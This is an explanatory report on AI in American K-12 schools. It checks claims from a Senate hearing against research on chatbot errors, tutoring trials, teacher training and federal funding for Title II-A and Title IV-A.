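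The researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, recruited through a university-affiliated laboratory and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They don't mention any schoolchildren among the participants. Everyone answered seven questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

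In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot on the same screen, which they could use or ignore. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. For each question, the researchers used hidden instructions to make it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. Either way, it added a short explanation and sounded confident.

Mote told the senators that users accepted the chatbot's errors 80% of the time. Her footnote cites a Stanford review of research on AI in schools, but the number comes from this experiment, where it was 79.8%. It covers only the questions where people chose to open the chat, as Shaw explained in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They opened it on 52.8% of the questions with a planted error, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions.

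Even 42% is too high an estimate of the harm, because the planted answer was the mistake people tend to make without help. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. The share fell to 31.5% when a misleading chatbot was available, so the planted errors lowered the number of correct answers by about 14 per 100 questions. A chatbot that gave right answers raised the share to 71.0%.

Mote also said that users' confidence rose by "nearly twelve percent" because they mistook the chatbot's agreeable tone for correctness. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 65.3, a gap of 11.7 percentage points, or about 18%. Shaw and Nave compared two groups whose members each gave one overall rating at the end, so they did not observe anyone becoming more confident after accepting an error. The chatbot also gave its group right answers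 about half the time.

The third experiment supports Mote's worry better, because its 450 participants rated their confidence after every question. They were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. But the study doesn't show that an agreeable tone caused this, because the chatbot gave whichever answer its hidden instructions required, regardless of what the participant believed.

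Some participants in that experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. Teachers can give students quick feedback without the payments, but the researchers tested the two together, so feedback alone might do less.

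Shaw and Nave's findings partly support Jones's warning. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, but the study did not compare new users with experienced ones.

These results are limited evidence about a seventh-grade classroom. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents them as lessons for people who manage others, which better fits the adult participants. Children may surrender more readily because they know less, but this study can't establish that. It does support Murphy's reply to Mote that adults aren't immune. The chatbot was also designed to be wrong about half the time, far more often than a current one would be on such questions. The experiments therefore show how people respond to chatbot errors, not how often students will encounter them. Participants also took no later test of what they had learned.

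### What remains when the AI is gone

To find out whether students have learned anything, researchers have to test them without the AI. Stanford University's SCALE Initiative looked for well-designed studies of questions like this. Its review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), started with 818 papers. Software did the first screening, and researchers checked the papers it selected. They kept only 20, all randomized trials or careful comparisons of similar groups that met the standards of the federal What Works Clearinghouse. Fourteen concerned students' use of AI, half of them in universities and half in high schools abroad.

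Mote said the review had documented "a clear performance cliff", in which students' independent performance plummeted once the tool was removed. The review itself describes the effects without AI as "mixed".

The best evidence that practicing with AI can hurt students' performance without it is a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Over four 90-minute math sessions, some students practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that used teachers' guidance to give hints and withheld the answers, and some with only their textbooks. The students with the ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but they scored 17% lower than the textbook group on an exam without AI. Those with the hint version did about as well as the textbook group, so in this trial only the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores.

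Other studies in the review had mixed results. In Brazil, a year of automated feedback on essays raised students' scores on a high-stakes writing exam. At an American university, an AI tutor improved homework in a math course but not exam results.

In England, 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two passages of text. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who used only a chatbot, yet students preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. Students left to choose for themselves may therefore pick the method that teaches them less.

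A second footnote in Mote's testimony also mistakenly cites the Stanford review. It follows her warning that heavy reliance on automated tools can cut short the struggle students need to develop critical thinking and their own voices. That warning comes from a Brookings Institution report, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, which she cited in the previous footnote. She added that young people in the same research worried more about losing the ability to think than about losing jobs to AI.

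### American studies since the review

Mote's figure of "zero" high-quality causal studies in US K-12 schools came from a Stanford review by Fesler and colleagues, which covered papers only through September 2025. A November 2026 update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 strong causal papers, including five on US K-12 students. Two of those five are dated 2025, so "zero" was already out of date at the hearing, although Mote was citing Stanford's latest review at the time. The update still omits the Duval County reading study, perhaps because Stanford searches mainly for preprints.

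The five studies found quite different things:

- Two covered Coursemojo, an AI program that asks sixth graders questions about their reading and gives feedback on their writing. Students who used it scored higher on state tests than similar students who didn't. In one of the studies, a separate national test showed no significant difference.
- In a randomized trial with 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8, an AI tutor inside math software slowed students' practice and did not improve their learning overall on a later test.
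- In a small trial with 58 high school students, an interactive AI version of a textbook beat a static digital one, both immediately and three to seven days later.
- The fifth examined 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a math program, by students from fifth grade to college. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on unsupervised problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot. On later supervised questions, the odds of a right answer fell by about 25% for that type of problem, relative to problems built around graphs.

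The ALEKS result is the closest American evidence for Mote's cliff, but the effect is modest. A 25% fall in the odds would take a student with a 70% chance of answering correctly down to about 64%. The researchers could not see who had used a chatbot. Still, they compared two types of problem within the same program, so a general decline in math skills can't easily explain the difference. Their data also reflect what students do when nobody has designed the experience for them, which most trials miss.

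### The LearnLM trial

Mote's main evidence that AI works best alongside people was a British trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Eedi runs the math platform the schools were already using, so both organizations were testing their own products.

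The platform gave students short units of multiple-choice questions. A student who got the first question wrong received help and then tried the question again. For 91 students, the help was a pre-written hint matched to their mistake. The other 74 chatted online with a tutor. At the start of each chat, the platform randomly assigned the tutor either to write the messages alone or to supervise LearnLM.

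In supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message using the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. Its instructions were to ask guiding questions without revealing the answer. The tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood or run out of patience. This required them to judge when a student had struggled enough. They also changed the tone, for instance by deleting emojis that they thought students would find fake.

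| Help after a mistake | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most because students answered that question without help, on a new topic. Mote drew on it when she told Murphy that learning rises about 4.5 percentage points when a human works alone with a student and 10 points when AI assists. Those are the exact differences between the column's other two results and the 56.2% for hints.

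Her numbers are therefore right, but she left out that both are comparisons with a written hint. The advantage of supervised AI over a human tutor was 5.5 points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. The trial's researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. Because each chat was randomly assigned separately, the same student could have both kinds, so the trial can't show what months of AI tutoring would do.

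In the trial, LearnLM wrote the messages and human tutors checked them, whereas Mote described the AI as supplying diagnostics and hints to a human. More importantly, no students used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show whether the tutors' checking improved learning, which is the point Mote used it to make.

Her written testimony also says that Eedi's analysis of student errors increases "classroom efficacy" by 27% when passed to teachers. The LearnLM paper she cites reports no such result. The nearest match is the gap between success rates of 93.0% and 65.4% on the second try, which is 27.6 percentage points. If that is the source, the 27% figure compares a live chat with a written hint, on a question the student had just discussed. Human tutors without AI achieved almost the same gain.

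Mote could have said more about another trial, which she mentioned only indirectly when she cited the Stanford review's finding on support for tutors. Fesler and colleagues describe an experiment with 900 tutors and 1,800 American K-12 students in which a program called Tutor CoPilot suggested what tutors might say next. Students whose tutors had the program were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students whose tutors had low ratings. In this trial the human tutor stayed in charge of the conversation, and the comparison group also had human tutors.

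### Why AI can help one student and harm another

Suppose a student using the invented algebra tutor solves 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and gets 9, because she forgot to multiply the 4 by 3. If the tutor asks her to check what the 3 applies to, she may notice the mistake and reach the correct answer, 17. If she later sees 4(x − 3) = 3x + 2 on a test, she has a good chance of getting the correct answer, 14.

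With an unrestricted chatbot, she can paste in the first equation and copy 17. Her homework is now correct, but neither she nor her teacher has discovered her mistake. On the test she again forgets to multiply and answers 5. The chatbot gave her the right answer, but she learned less than she would have from getting the homework wrong.

This probably explains much of the contrast between the British and Turkish trials. In Britain, students had to attempt a question before they got help, the model had instructions to withhold the answer, and students were soon tested on their own in the next unit. In Turkey, students with the ordinary chatbot could get solutions whenever they liked. But the trials also differed in their AI models, countries and comparison groups, so nobody can say how much of the contrast came from human supervision. The hint version in Turkey avoided the harm without a tutor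 reading each message.

Withholding answers isn't always better. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 American college students in which those who immediately received the right answer and an explanation outscored those who first received encouragement and hints. An explanation may help more when a student doesn't know enough to use a hint. In the large American trial of a math tutor, AI help improved results on one practiced item, but only when the software required three correct answers in a row before students could move on, which made copying less useful.

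A trial in Sierra Leone took place in a setting closer to an ordinary class. Teachers built Google's Guided Learning chatbot into half of their math lessons for eight weeks, and students worked in pairs and then discussed the problems. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained more. Teachers set the goals and led the discussion but didn't have to approve every message, so this supervision costs less than having a tutor check each reply.

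### The claim about reading on screens

Mote also told the senators that reading on screens is "six to eight times less effective" than reading physical books for building deep comprehension, except for students with disabilities who need digital text. She cited a 2018 meta-analysis by Pablo Delgado and colleagues, which combined the results of earlier studies.

That paper found a much smaller difference. Readers understood texts better in print by about 0.21 standard deviations, which would put an average screen reader at roughly the 42nd percentile of print readers. The advantage of print was larger under time pressure, and the paper found no advantage for purely narrative texts.

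The "six to eight times" figure seems to come from publicity for a 2023 meta-analysis at the University of Valencia, which examined the link between how much people read on screens for leisure and how well they understood texts in general. It found a very weak correlation, about 0.05, whereas earlier studies had found a link several times stronger for leisure reading in print. The figure is a ratio between two correlations, so it doesn't mean that a child understands a sixth as much of a chapter on a tablet as in print. Much leisure reading on screens also consists of messages and social media posts, which are hardly comparable to books.

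There is still a reasonable case for printed books in reading lessons, because even a modest advantage adds up over years of schooling. The research Mote cited supports a preference for paper, but her figure would make almost any reading on a screen look like a waste of time.

### When teachers rely on AI

Teachers can also surrender their judgment to AI. Walker and colleagues summarize a semester-long Turkish trial in which some of the 193 teachers received a chatbot for planning, feedback and other work, while the rest continued as usual. Those with the chatbot used it mostly to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI.

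Average exam scores did not change significantly, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. These teachers may have had the most to gain from good materials but been the least able to spot bad ones. The trial did not show that light editing caused the drop.

An earlier trial in England was more encouraging. Science teachers who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it saved about 25 minutes a week on lesson preparation, and experts who did not know which lessons had involved AI found no loss of quality. Unlike the Turkish researchers, however, the experts assessed the materials rather than the students, and a lesson plan that looks good can still bore a class.

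A simple safeguard is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In a trial with 42 American undergraduates, those who had to do this rated the AI as less credible than those with unrestricted access did. A teacher could do the same with a term paper by deciding on a grade before reading the software's suggestion. This saves less time than approving the suggestion.

### How QuantHub reviews AI-drafted lessons

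At QuantHub, Jones's company, instructional designers, faculty and subject experts review what AI agents draft for the curriculum before it reaches students. Jones said the time needed to produce a module had fallen from roughly 200 hours to about six "without compromising rigor or accuracy", but his testimony includes no error rate from before or after the change.

Suppose the agents draft a module on averages for ninth graders, with 30 pages of lessons and 40 quiz questions. If three experts split the six hours equally and each reads everything, they have less than two minutes per page or question. That is enough to catch a wrong date or a badly worded sentence, but it leaves little time to solve each problem independently, check sources or work out how a confused student would read an explanation.

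One of the questions might list five salaries at a small company, $30,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $200,000, and ask what a typical employee earns. The draft's answer is $70,000. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find that this is the correct average and may move on. But four of the five employees earn less than that, and the median of $40,000 is a much better answer. The draft leaves out the idea that the lesson should have taught, and reviewers can easily overlook an omission in a fluent draft.

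The Wharton experiments give some reason to worry about this, because people often accepted a plausible wrong answer even when they were paid to be right. QuantHub's reviewers know their subjects and are there specifically to find faults, so they should do considerably better than those participants. The company could test this by planting 20 known mistakes in drafts without telling the reviewers. If they found 15, about a quarter of such mistakes would probably be reaching students.

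The LearnLM trial has a similar gap in its evidence. It reported only five factual errors among the 3,617 drafts, but according to its description of the method, the researchers searched for errors in the messages that tutors had changed. The count would therefore leave out any error that a tutor approved without noticing. Such an error would have affected only one student's chat, whereas an error in a QuantHub module goes to every class that uses it.

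Even a thorough review can't replace trying the module with a class. By Jones's figures, the new process saves about 194 hours per module. If a tenth of that time went to a classroom trial, development would still be many times faster than before, and the trial could reveal misunderstandings, such as half the class coming away thinking that most employees earn $70,000.

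## Training teachers, and paying for it

A teacher who plans a lesson with a chatbot has to check a fluent draft for mistakes and omissions, often the night before class and without the team of reviewers that QuantHub has. In the Turkish trial, teachers mostly accepted such drafts with little revision. All three witnesses told the senators that teachers needed better preparation for this work, and Vilcarino reported that Mote considered money for training the most pressing need.

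None of them put teacher training first in writing, however. It was second among Marten's three priorities and Jones's three requests, and Mote listed it after a federal technology office, research and cybersecurity. They argued mainly that other safeguards fail without it. Delaware's lab could correctly report that the hypothetical algebra tutor gives hints instead of answers, but a teacher would still have to notice if a student pasted the homework into a different chatbot.

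### What the witnesses wanted training to contain

Marten spoke mostly about the conditions in which teachers learn. According to K-12 Dive, she said training could not be an "afterthought" or a "tiny line item" added once a district had bought a big AI platform. She wanted teachers to have time to learn, a voice in the process, and coaching that lets them work together and build trust. In her written statement, she said Delaware was closing the gap with statewide guidance and professional learning, but she didn't say how many teachers had taken part or for how long.

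Mote wanted teacher training to cover the cognitive science of using technology in class, so that teachers could recognize cognitive surrender and the "empathy gap", in which a chatbot uses sympathetic words but feels no sympathy. She also asked Congress to pay teachers for the work AI has added to their jobs, such as checking its output, helping their schools evaluate tools, and dealing with suspected cheating.

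Jones wanted training built around lessons that teachers could use immediately. He wrote that the breakthrough in Alabama was short units that match existing state standards in math, science, social studies and career education, "not a better course." A ninth-grade math teacher could use the module on averages in the algebra class she already teaches. Although he sells curriculum, Jones called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and said most of the difficulty lay in helping schools change how they work. He reported that Alabama's teachers and administrators had earned "thousands" of training hours, which could mean a week each for a hundred people or an hour each for several thousand.

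Jones's units would probably be the easiest for a busy teacher to adopt, but they mainly teach students about AI and data. Teachers wouldn't necessarily learn from them when students should stop using the chatbot, which is closer to what Mote had in mind.

### How many teachers have had any

Mote's written testimony cites a Carnegie Learning survey in which 57% of schools and districts provided no training on the safe use or monitoring of AI. This seems to contradict a finding by Education Week's research center that 58% of teachers had attended at least one training session on using AI by March 2026.

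| Result | Source | Who it describes | When | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% lacked it | Youngstown State University, cited by Mote | Teachers | 2024 | "Substantial" training in using AI in class |
| 57% gave none | Carnegie Learning, cited by Mote | Schools and districts | 2025 | Training on safe use or monitoring |
| 50% had it | Education Week, reported by Sparks | Teachers | Reported in February 2026 | At least some training in AI tools |
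| 58% had it | Education Week, reported by Vilcarino | Teachers | March 2026 | At least one session on using AI at work |
| 17% had it | Senators' letter to the GAO | Unclear | Unclear | "Some" training |

The 57% and 58% figures can both be right. A teacher who attended a 45-minute demonstration of a lesson-planning chatbot counts toward the 58%, and her school could still count toward the 57% if the presenter didn't cover safety. She may also have found the training herself, through a union or an online course. Carnegie Learning sells math software to schools, and Mote's testimony doesn't include how many people answered the company's survey or what jobs they held.

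Speaking to the senators, Mote said that more than half of schools had failed to provide any training on safe use, as quoted by Vilcarino, and that "barely half" had provided training on AI since 2022, as reported by K-12 Dive. Both can be true, because training on AI covers more than its safe use.

Her 69% figure was out of date. Education Week found that 58% of teachers had attended at least one training session, nearly double the share in the first three months of 2024. The share who had attended none had therefore fallen from roughly 70% to 42% by the time of the hearing. Many of the 58% may still lack "substantial" training, but a 2024 survey can't show how many.

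The 17% in the senators' letter is the hardest figure to trace to a survey, and it looks too low for 2026. Even in early 2024, about 30% of teachers told Education Week that they had attended a training session, so the 17% probably comes from an older survey or one that defined training more strictly.

The March survey is the most recent of these and the best guide to how far basic training has spread. It sets a very low bar, though, since a single session would not meet the federal definition of professional development. The Every Student Succeeds Act defines it as sustained and built into teachers' work, and specifically excludes one-day and short-term workshops. Sparks also found that the content of the training varied widely.

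In *Ranking Member Bonamici Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Hearing on AI*, Bonamici (2026), an Oregon Democrat, told a House subcommittee in February that many teachers without suitable training were turning to AI to lighten their workload.

### Whether training makes a difference

These surveys count attendance, which doesn't show what teachers learned. Teachers' confidence isn't a much better measure. Marten wrote that success with AI depends on educators' "understanding and confidence", but people in one of the Wharton experiments were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. A workshop could make teachers more willing to use AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

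A convincing test would give the same AI tool to two similar groups of teachers, train only one group, and compare how both groups taught and what their students learned. None of the witnesses presented such a study.

The trials of teachers described earlier don't isolate the effect of training. In England, the science teachers in the comparison group worked without ChatGPT and without the guide to using it, so the guide may have contributed nothing to the time saved. The Tutor CoPilot results suggest that help during a lesson can work, but that experiment didn't compare such help with a course beforehand.

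Coaching in general has better evidence behind it, which supports Marten's version of the request. A 2018 meta-analysis by Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan combined 60 studies of teacher coaching, mostly in reading and conducted long before classroom chatbots. Coaching improved teaching by about 0.49 standard deviations and student achievement by about 0.18, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The effects were smaller in programs with more teachers, so a statewide program may achieve less.

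Nobody knows whether coaching about AI would do as well. A reading coach can rely on decades of research into how children learn to read, whereas an AI coach would have to advise on products that change within a semester. Mote hopes training will prevent cognitive surrender, but in the Wharton study people followed most of the chatbot's wrong advice even with payment and immediate feedback. Teachers who know their subject should do better, though a lecture about the danger probably won't be enough.

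Teachers are already using AI, so the lack of evidence doesn't justify leaving them untrained. But it is a good reason to introduce new programs in some schools first and test students without AI. Suppose 60 schools use the algebra tutor and a district can afford to coach teachers in only 30 of them this year. If it chooses the 30 by lottery, it can compare the two groups fairly for little more than the cost of the tests.

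### How Title II-A and Title IV-A money reaches a school

Mote asked Congress to "fully fund" two grants and to expand what schools may spend them on. One of them, Title II-A, is the main federal program for improving teaching. Congress approved about $2.2 billion for it in the current budget (Lieberman, 2026, *House GOP Endorses Education Cuts as Talks on Trump's Budget Begin*).

The Education Department divides the money among the states by a formula that gives 80% of the weight to the number of school-age children in poverty and 20% to the total number of school-age children. States can keep about 5%, plus a little for training principals, and they pass the rest to districts using the same weights. Districts don't have to compete for the money, so even a small one without a grant writer gets its share.

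AI training has to compete with the other uses of Title II-A money that the law allows. Districts also use it to recruit teachers, mentor new ones, train principals, run evaluation systems and hire extra staff to reduce class sizes. They must also offer a fair share of the services to private school teachers. Much of the money already goes to salaries, so a district that wants to spend more on AI training may have to cut a position such as a reading coach.

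The Committee for Education Funding, a coalition that lobbies for federal education spending, lists the grant at $2.190 billion in its table for the previous year's budget (CEF, 2025). That is about $684 for each of the roughly 3.2 million public school teachers in the United States, though poor districts get considerably more per teacher and wealthy ones less.

An average district with 300 teachers would receive about $195,000 after the state's 5%. If a coach costs $100,000 in salary and benefits, the grant would not quite pay for two. If the district spent a tenth of the money on AI, it would have $65 per teacher, less than half of the $150 a substitute costs per day.

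Mote's proposal to pay teachers for checking AI output would cost far more. She gave no estimate, but one hour a week for 36 weeks, at an assumed $40 an hour, would cost $1,440 per teacher. For all 3.2 million teachers, that would be about $4.6 billion a year, more than twice the entire grant. Paying only the teachers who help evaluate products would cost much less, and one careful evaluation can serve a whole district.

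It is also unclear what she meant by "fully fund". The Every Student Succeeds Act authorized up to about $2.296 billion a year for Title II-A through 2020. Raising the grant to that level would add only about $33 per teacher.

Title IV-A is smaller and broader. It would get about $1.4 billion under the Senate's bill for fiscal 2026, according to a Utah Legislature summary. States and districts receive the money roughly in proportion to their Title I funding for low-income students. A district that gets at least $30,000 must spend at least 20% on a well-rounded education, which can include music or college counseling, and at least 20% on students' safety and health, which can include mental health services. It must also spend some of the money on using technology effectively.

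If every district spent only the minimum on the first two purposes, at most about $840 million would be left for technology. Districts can spend no more than 15% of their technology money on devices, software and other infrastructure, so the law already pushes this part of the grant toward training.

Districts can also transfer money from either grant into certain other federal programs, so a larger appropriation would allow more AI training but would not guarantee any.

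### The fight over the 2027 budget

The House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 on June 9 to abolish Title II-A (*Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act*, 2026), a week before Mote asked the Senate to fully fund it.

The House bill would end Title II-A from the 2027-28 school year. It would also cancel $1.6 billion of the $2.2 billion that Congress had already approved, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Education Funding Proposal* (2026) by AASA, the school superintendents' association. AASA objected that districts were due to receive that money in October and had already budgeted for it. The bill would raise Title IV-A by $5 million, less than a quarter of one percent of the loss.

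The Trump administration wants to eliminate Title II-A too, Lieberman reported in June. Its budget request would fold several smaller programs, including one for literacy, into a new grant called MEGA, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The administration proposed cutting the Education Department's overall budget by 4%, and the House committee proposed cutting it by 10%. The department currently has $79.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

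Senate Republicans, by contrast, released a bill on November 16 that would preserve virtually all current funding for federal education programs (Lieberman, 2026, *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown*). The bill should keep Title II-A at or near $2.2 billion.

*Senate committee’s FY27 plan gives Education Department 19% boost* (Arundel, 2026) reports more money for special education and level funding for Title I. The 19% increase would be about $15 billion, spread across the whole department, which also pays for college aid. That is nearly seven times the size of Title II-A, so the overall increase is weak evidence that teacher training would get much more money.

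The Senate bill slightly increases funding for the kind of workforce education grant Jones wanted to change. ACTE's *Senate Releases FY 2027 Education Funding Bill* reports an extra $10 million for Perkins grants, which support career and technical education, bringing them to about $1.45 billion. The increase of less than 1% would not meet Jones's request, because he asked for such money to be divided in a way that gives training as much weight as content.

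Congress has not settled these differences. In September it passed a temporary measure that carried current education funding into the new fiscal year, according to *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December* (Lieberman, 2026). That measure expires on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that another extension was the most likely outcome. The administration had reportedly suggested ending it on March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. If Congress misses the deadline, federal agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year.

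The House plan is less likely to become law. Congress rejected almost all of the same cuts last year, and a final bill will need some Democratic votes to pass the Senate. Title II-A funding will therefore most likely stay level, though it will buy less as salaries rise. An extension until March would probably do little harm to training this school year, because most of the disputed money is for 2027-28. But districts usually plan their next budgets in the spring, and they may be reluctant to hire a coach while the House wants to abolish the grant that would pay for the job.

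### Training from other funders

In May 2026, the Computer Science Teachers Association began a two-year project to help schools in several states teach basic computer science and AI skills. The National Science Foundation is providing $11 million for it as part of President Trump's executive order on AI education. The administration is paying for some AI education while trying to end Title II-A, the main grant for training teachers, but the project's $5.5 million a year is only about 0.25% of that grant.

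AI companies have promised training on a larger scale. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $23 million to the American Federation of Teachers, a union, for a National Academy for AI Instruction. Sparks reports that the academy aims to develop training and credentials for 400,000 teachers. The pledge works out to $57.50 per teacher, enough for an online course or a short workshop but not for months of coaching.

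In February, Google announced a plan with ISTE-ASCD, an association for education technology and curriculum staff, to provide AI literacy training for 6 million teachers. That is nearly twice the number of public school teachers in the country, so the target must include many other educators. The program will almost certainly have to rely on online material to reach that many people.

The objection is that these companies are teaching people to use products they sell. At a House hearing in February, Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, worried that teachers lack the time to sort through competing offers and could depend too heavily on what the industry offers. West Virginia is already training its teachers to use Microsoft's Copilot for lesson plans and other materials. Teachers who have learned one assistant well have a reason to keep using it, which gives their district a reason to keep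 paying for it.

Company training is often free, and a company knows its own product, including settings that a general course might miss. If a district has already bought Copilot, its teachers need practice with Copilot. The bias is more likely to show in what a course leaves out. A Google course might explain clearly how to write a quiz with Gemini but never mention the English students who remembered more from taking notes than from using a chatbot.

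Giving the money to a union could help if the union controls the lessons and can criticize its sponsors' products. The academy's course materials will be better evidence of whether it has that independence than the number of teachers who complete the courses.

ISTE-ASCD has a harder problem because Ohio plans to use its product directory to help districts choose software, and Google makes some of that software. That doesn't mean the directory favors Google, but Ohio should ask how the organization keeps its product information separate from its partnerships. Districts could also use Title II-A money for training that a vendor has little reason to offer, such as how to compare rival products or decide when a class should do without AI.

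## What Congress and federal agencies were asked to do, and what they did

The witnesses asked the federal government for research and money for training, and Mote also wanted a federal office to lead work on school technology. Twelve days before the hearing, Senators Tuberville, Blunt Rochester and Kaine had asked the GAO to investigate AI in K-12 education.

### The GAO study

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published the letter, which groups the questions under learning, teachers and special education.

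On learning, the senators asked how often students use AI, for what kinds of assignments and under whose supervision, and how it affects their achievement and critical thinking. They also asked whether general-purpose chatbots and educational products affect learning differently. Mote based much of her testimony on that distinction.

They asked who trains teachers, whether tools need approval before use, and how much states and districts spend on both. The letter's figure of 17% for teachers with AI training comes from a survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India, who could choose more than one description of their experience with AI. It is therefore a poor estimate of how many American teachers have had training, and it doesn't conflict with Education Week's 58%.

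The special education questions concern Individualized Education Programs (IEPs), the legally required plans of goals and services for each student with a disability. The senators asked how students use AI tools named in their plans, how teachers use AI to draft the plans, and who oversees the drafting. If a teacher asks a chatbot for a reading goal for a third grader with dyslexia, for example, it might suggest 90 words a minute, which is plausible for the grade, even though this child reads 40. If the teacher pastes in the child's evaluation to get a better answer, a private company may then hold her diagnosis.

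Legis1 lists student data privacy among the subjects of the study, but the senators did not devote a separate group of questions to it. They raised privacy as a concern about tools for students with disabilities and asked whether teachers who draft IEPs with AI have been taught about privacy and the law. They did not ask about AI companions or cyberattacks.

In a typical study, GAO staff agree with the senators' offices on what to cover. They then collect documents and data, conduct interviews, send a draft to the federal agencies concerned for comment, and publish a report, often with recommendations. An agency can reject a recommendation, but it must tell Congress within 180 days what it has done in response.

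For a study of assistive technology in special education, the GAO interviewed officials in eight school districts. All eight used federal, state or regional resources to train staff or provide the technology to students. The interviews can show how schools handle a problem, but eight of the country's roughly 13,000 districts are too few to show how common the problem is.

The GAO also doesn't usually run classroom trials. On critical thinking, it will probably summarize other people's research and may conclude that the long-term effects are unknown. It is better placed to collect information that few others have gathered, such as what districts spend on AI and who checks an IEP drafted by a chatbot.

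By the time of the hearing, the GAO had replied that it planned to start very soon, according to Legis1. It appears to have published no findings by early December, but such studies often take a year or more. A separate request from the House Committee on Education and Workforce concerns AI in college admissions and scholarships, not K-12 schools.

### The Office of Educational Technology

Mote wanted Congress to restore the Education Department's Office of Educational Technology, which the Trump administration closed during department-wide layoffs in 2025, K-12 Dive reported. The office wrote national plans for technology in schools and published advice on AI for educators and software developers. It did not regulate products or decide which ones schools could buy.

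Even the senators' letter to the GAO relies on a report the office published in May 2023 for its claim that AI tools are clearly most effective when they support human teaching. The report came out before nearly all the trials of chatbots in schools, so it can't settle whether the claim is true.

The office Mote described would do much more than the old one. It would evaluate classroom technology, give families safety advice in plain language, and run a national laboratory on children's safety with AI at school. It would also work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal center that evaluates AI models, to develop standard measures for judging products. Public money would then go "exclusively" to products verified as safe, accessible and effective for teaching.

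For anything bought with public money, that last condition would come close to the compulsory approval Murphy proposed. Few products could meet a strict version soon, since only 21% of the purpose-built tools in Instructure's sample had a study that found a benefit. Congress would also have to write the rule carefully, because federal law restricts the federal government's control over schools' choice of teaching materials. Mote did not suggest a budget or staffing level.

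No federal office has taken over all of the old office's work. A White House task force coordinates the administration's AI education initiatives, but it doesn't independently evaluate school products. Schools therefore rely more on states, professional associations and vendors. Mote's organizations do some of this work, so they could gain influence or partnerships from a new federal office, or lose some of their role to it.

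### Moving the department's work to other agencies

Mote said the new office could instead belong to the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Labor. The suggestion was practical because the administration had already begun moving education programs to other agencies. In November 2025, the Education Department announced agreements for them to help run many of its programs, with Labor taking on much of the K-12 work.

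At the hearing, Blunt Rochester objected to a further transfer, of civil rights work and services for students with disabilities. She wanted Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the full HELP Committee, to call Education Secretary Linda McMahon to answer questions about it, according to her office.

McMahon has said her department's role is to restore state oversight and end "overreach from Washington", Legis1 reported. But moving a job from one federal agency to another doesn't in itself give states more power over it.

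The move could affect students who use AI or whose teachers do. If software meant to detect AI-written essays wrongly flags students still learning English, their parents might file a federal civil rights complaint. The agency handling it would need staff who understand both schools and the software. The GAO may also have to send any recommendations on IEPs to a different agency from the one responsible when the senators wrote their letter.

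### The research Mote proposed

Mote asked Congress to fund a joint research program at three agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports research across the sciences, including computing and education. The Institute of Education Sciences (IES) is the Education Department's research arm. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research, including work on how children's brains develop. She listed four subjects:

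- how sycophantic chatbots and instant automated feedback affect students' memory
- how long-term use of AI companions affects adolescents' psychology and development
- how to define and measure "screen value", meaning how useful time on a device is, rather than how long it lasts
- how "stealth assessments", which are tests built into software so that students hardly notice them, affect performance and emotional well-being over the long term

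The question about memory is the easiest to study. Researchers could randomly assign some classes to a tutor that corrects mistakes immediately and others to one that waits, then test everyone a month later without AI.

Researchers could not ethically assign 14-year-olds to confide in an AI companion for years. They could ask existing users to stop for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users, or follow a large group over time and try to account for other differences. A study that started with 12-year-olds in 2027 would not have results for them at age 18 until 2033, and the products would be very different by then. Schools deciding what to buy next year need shorter trials too.

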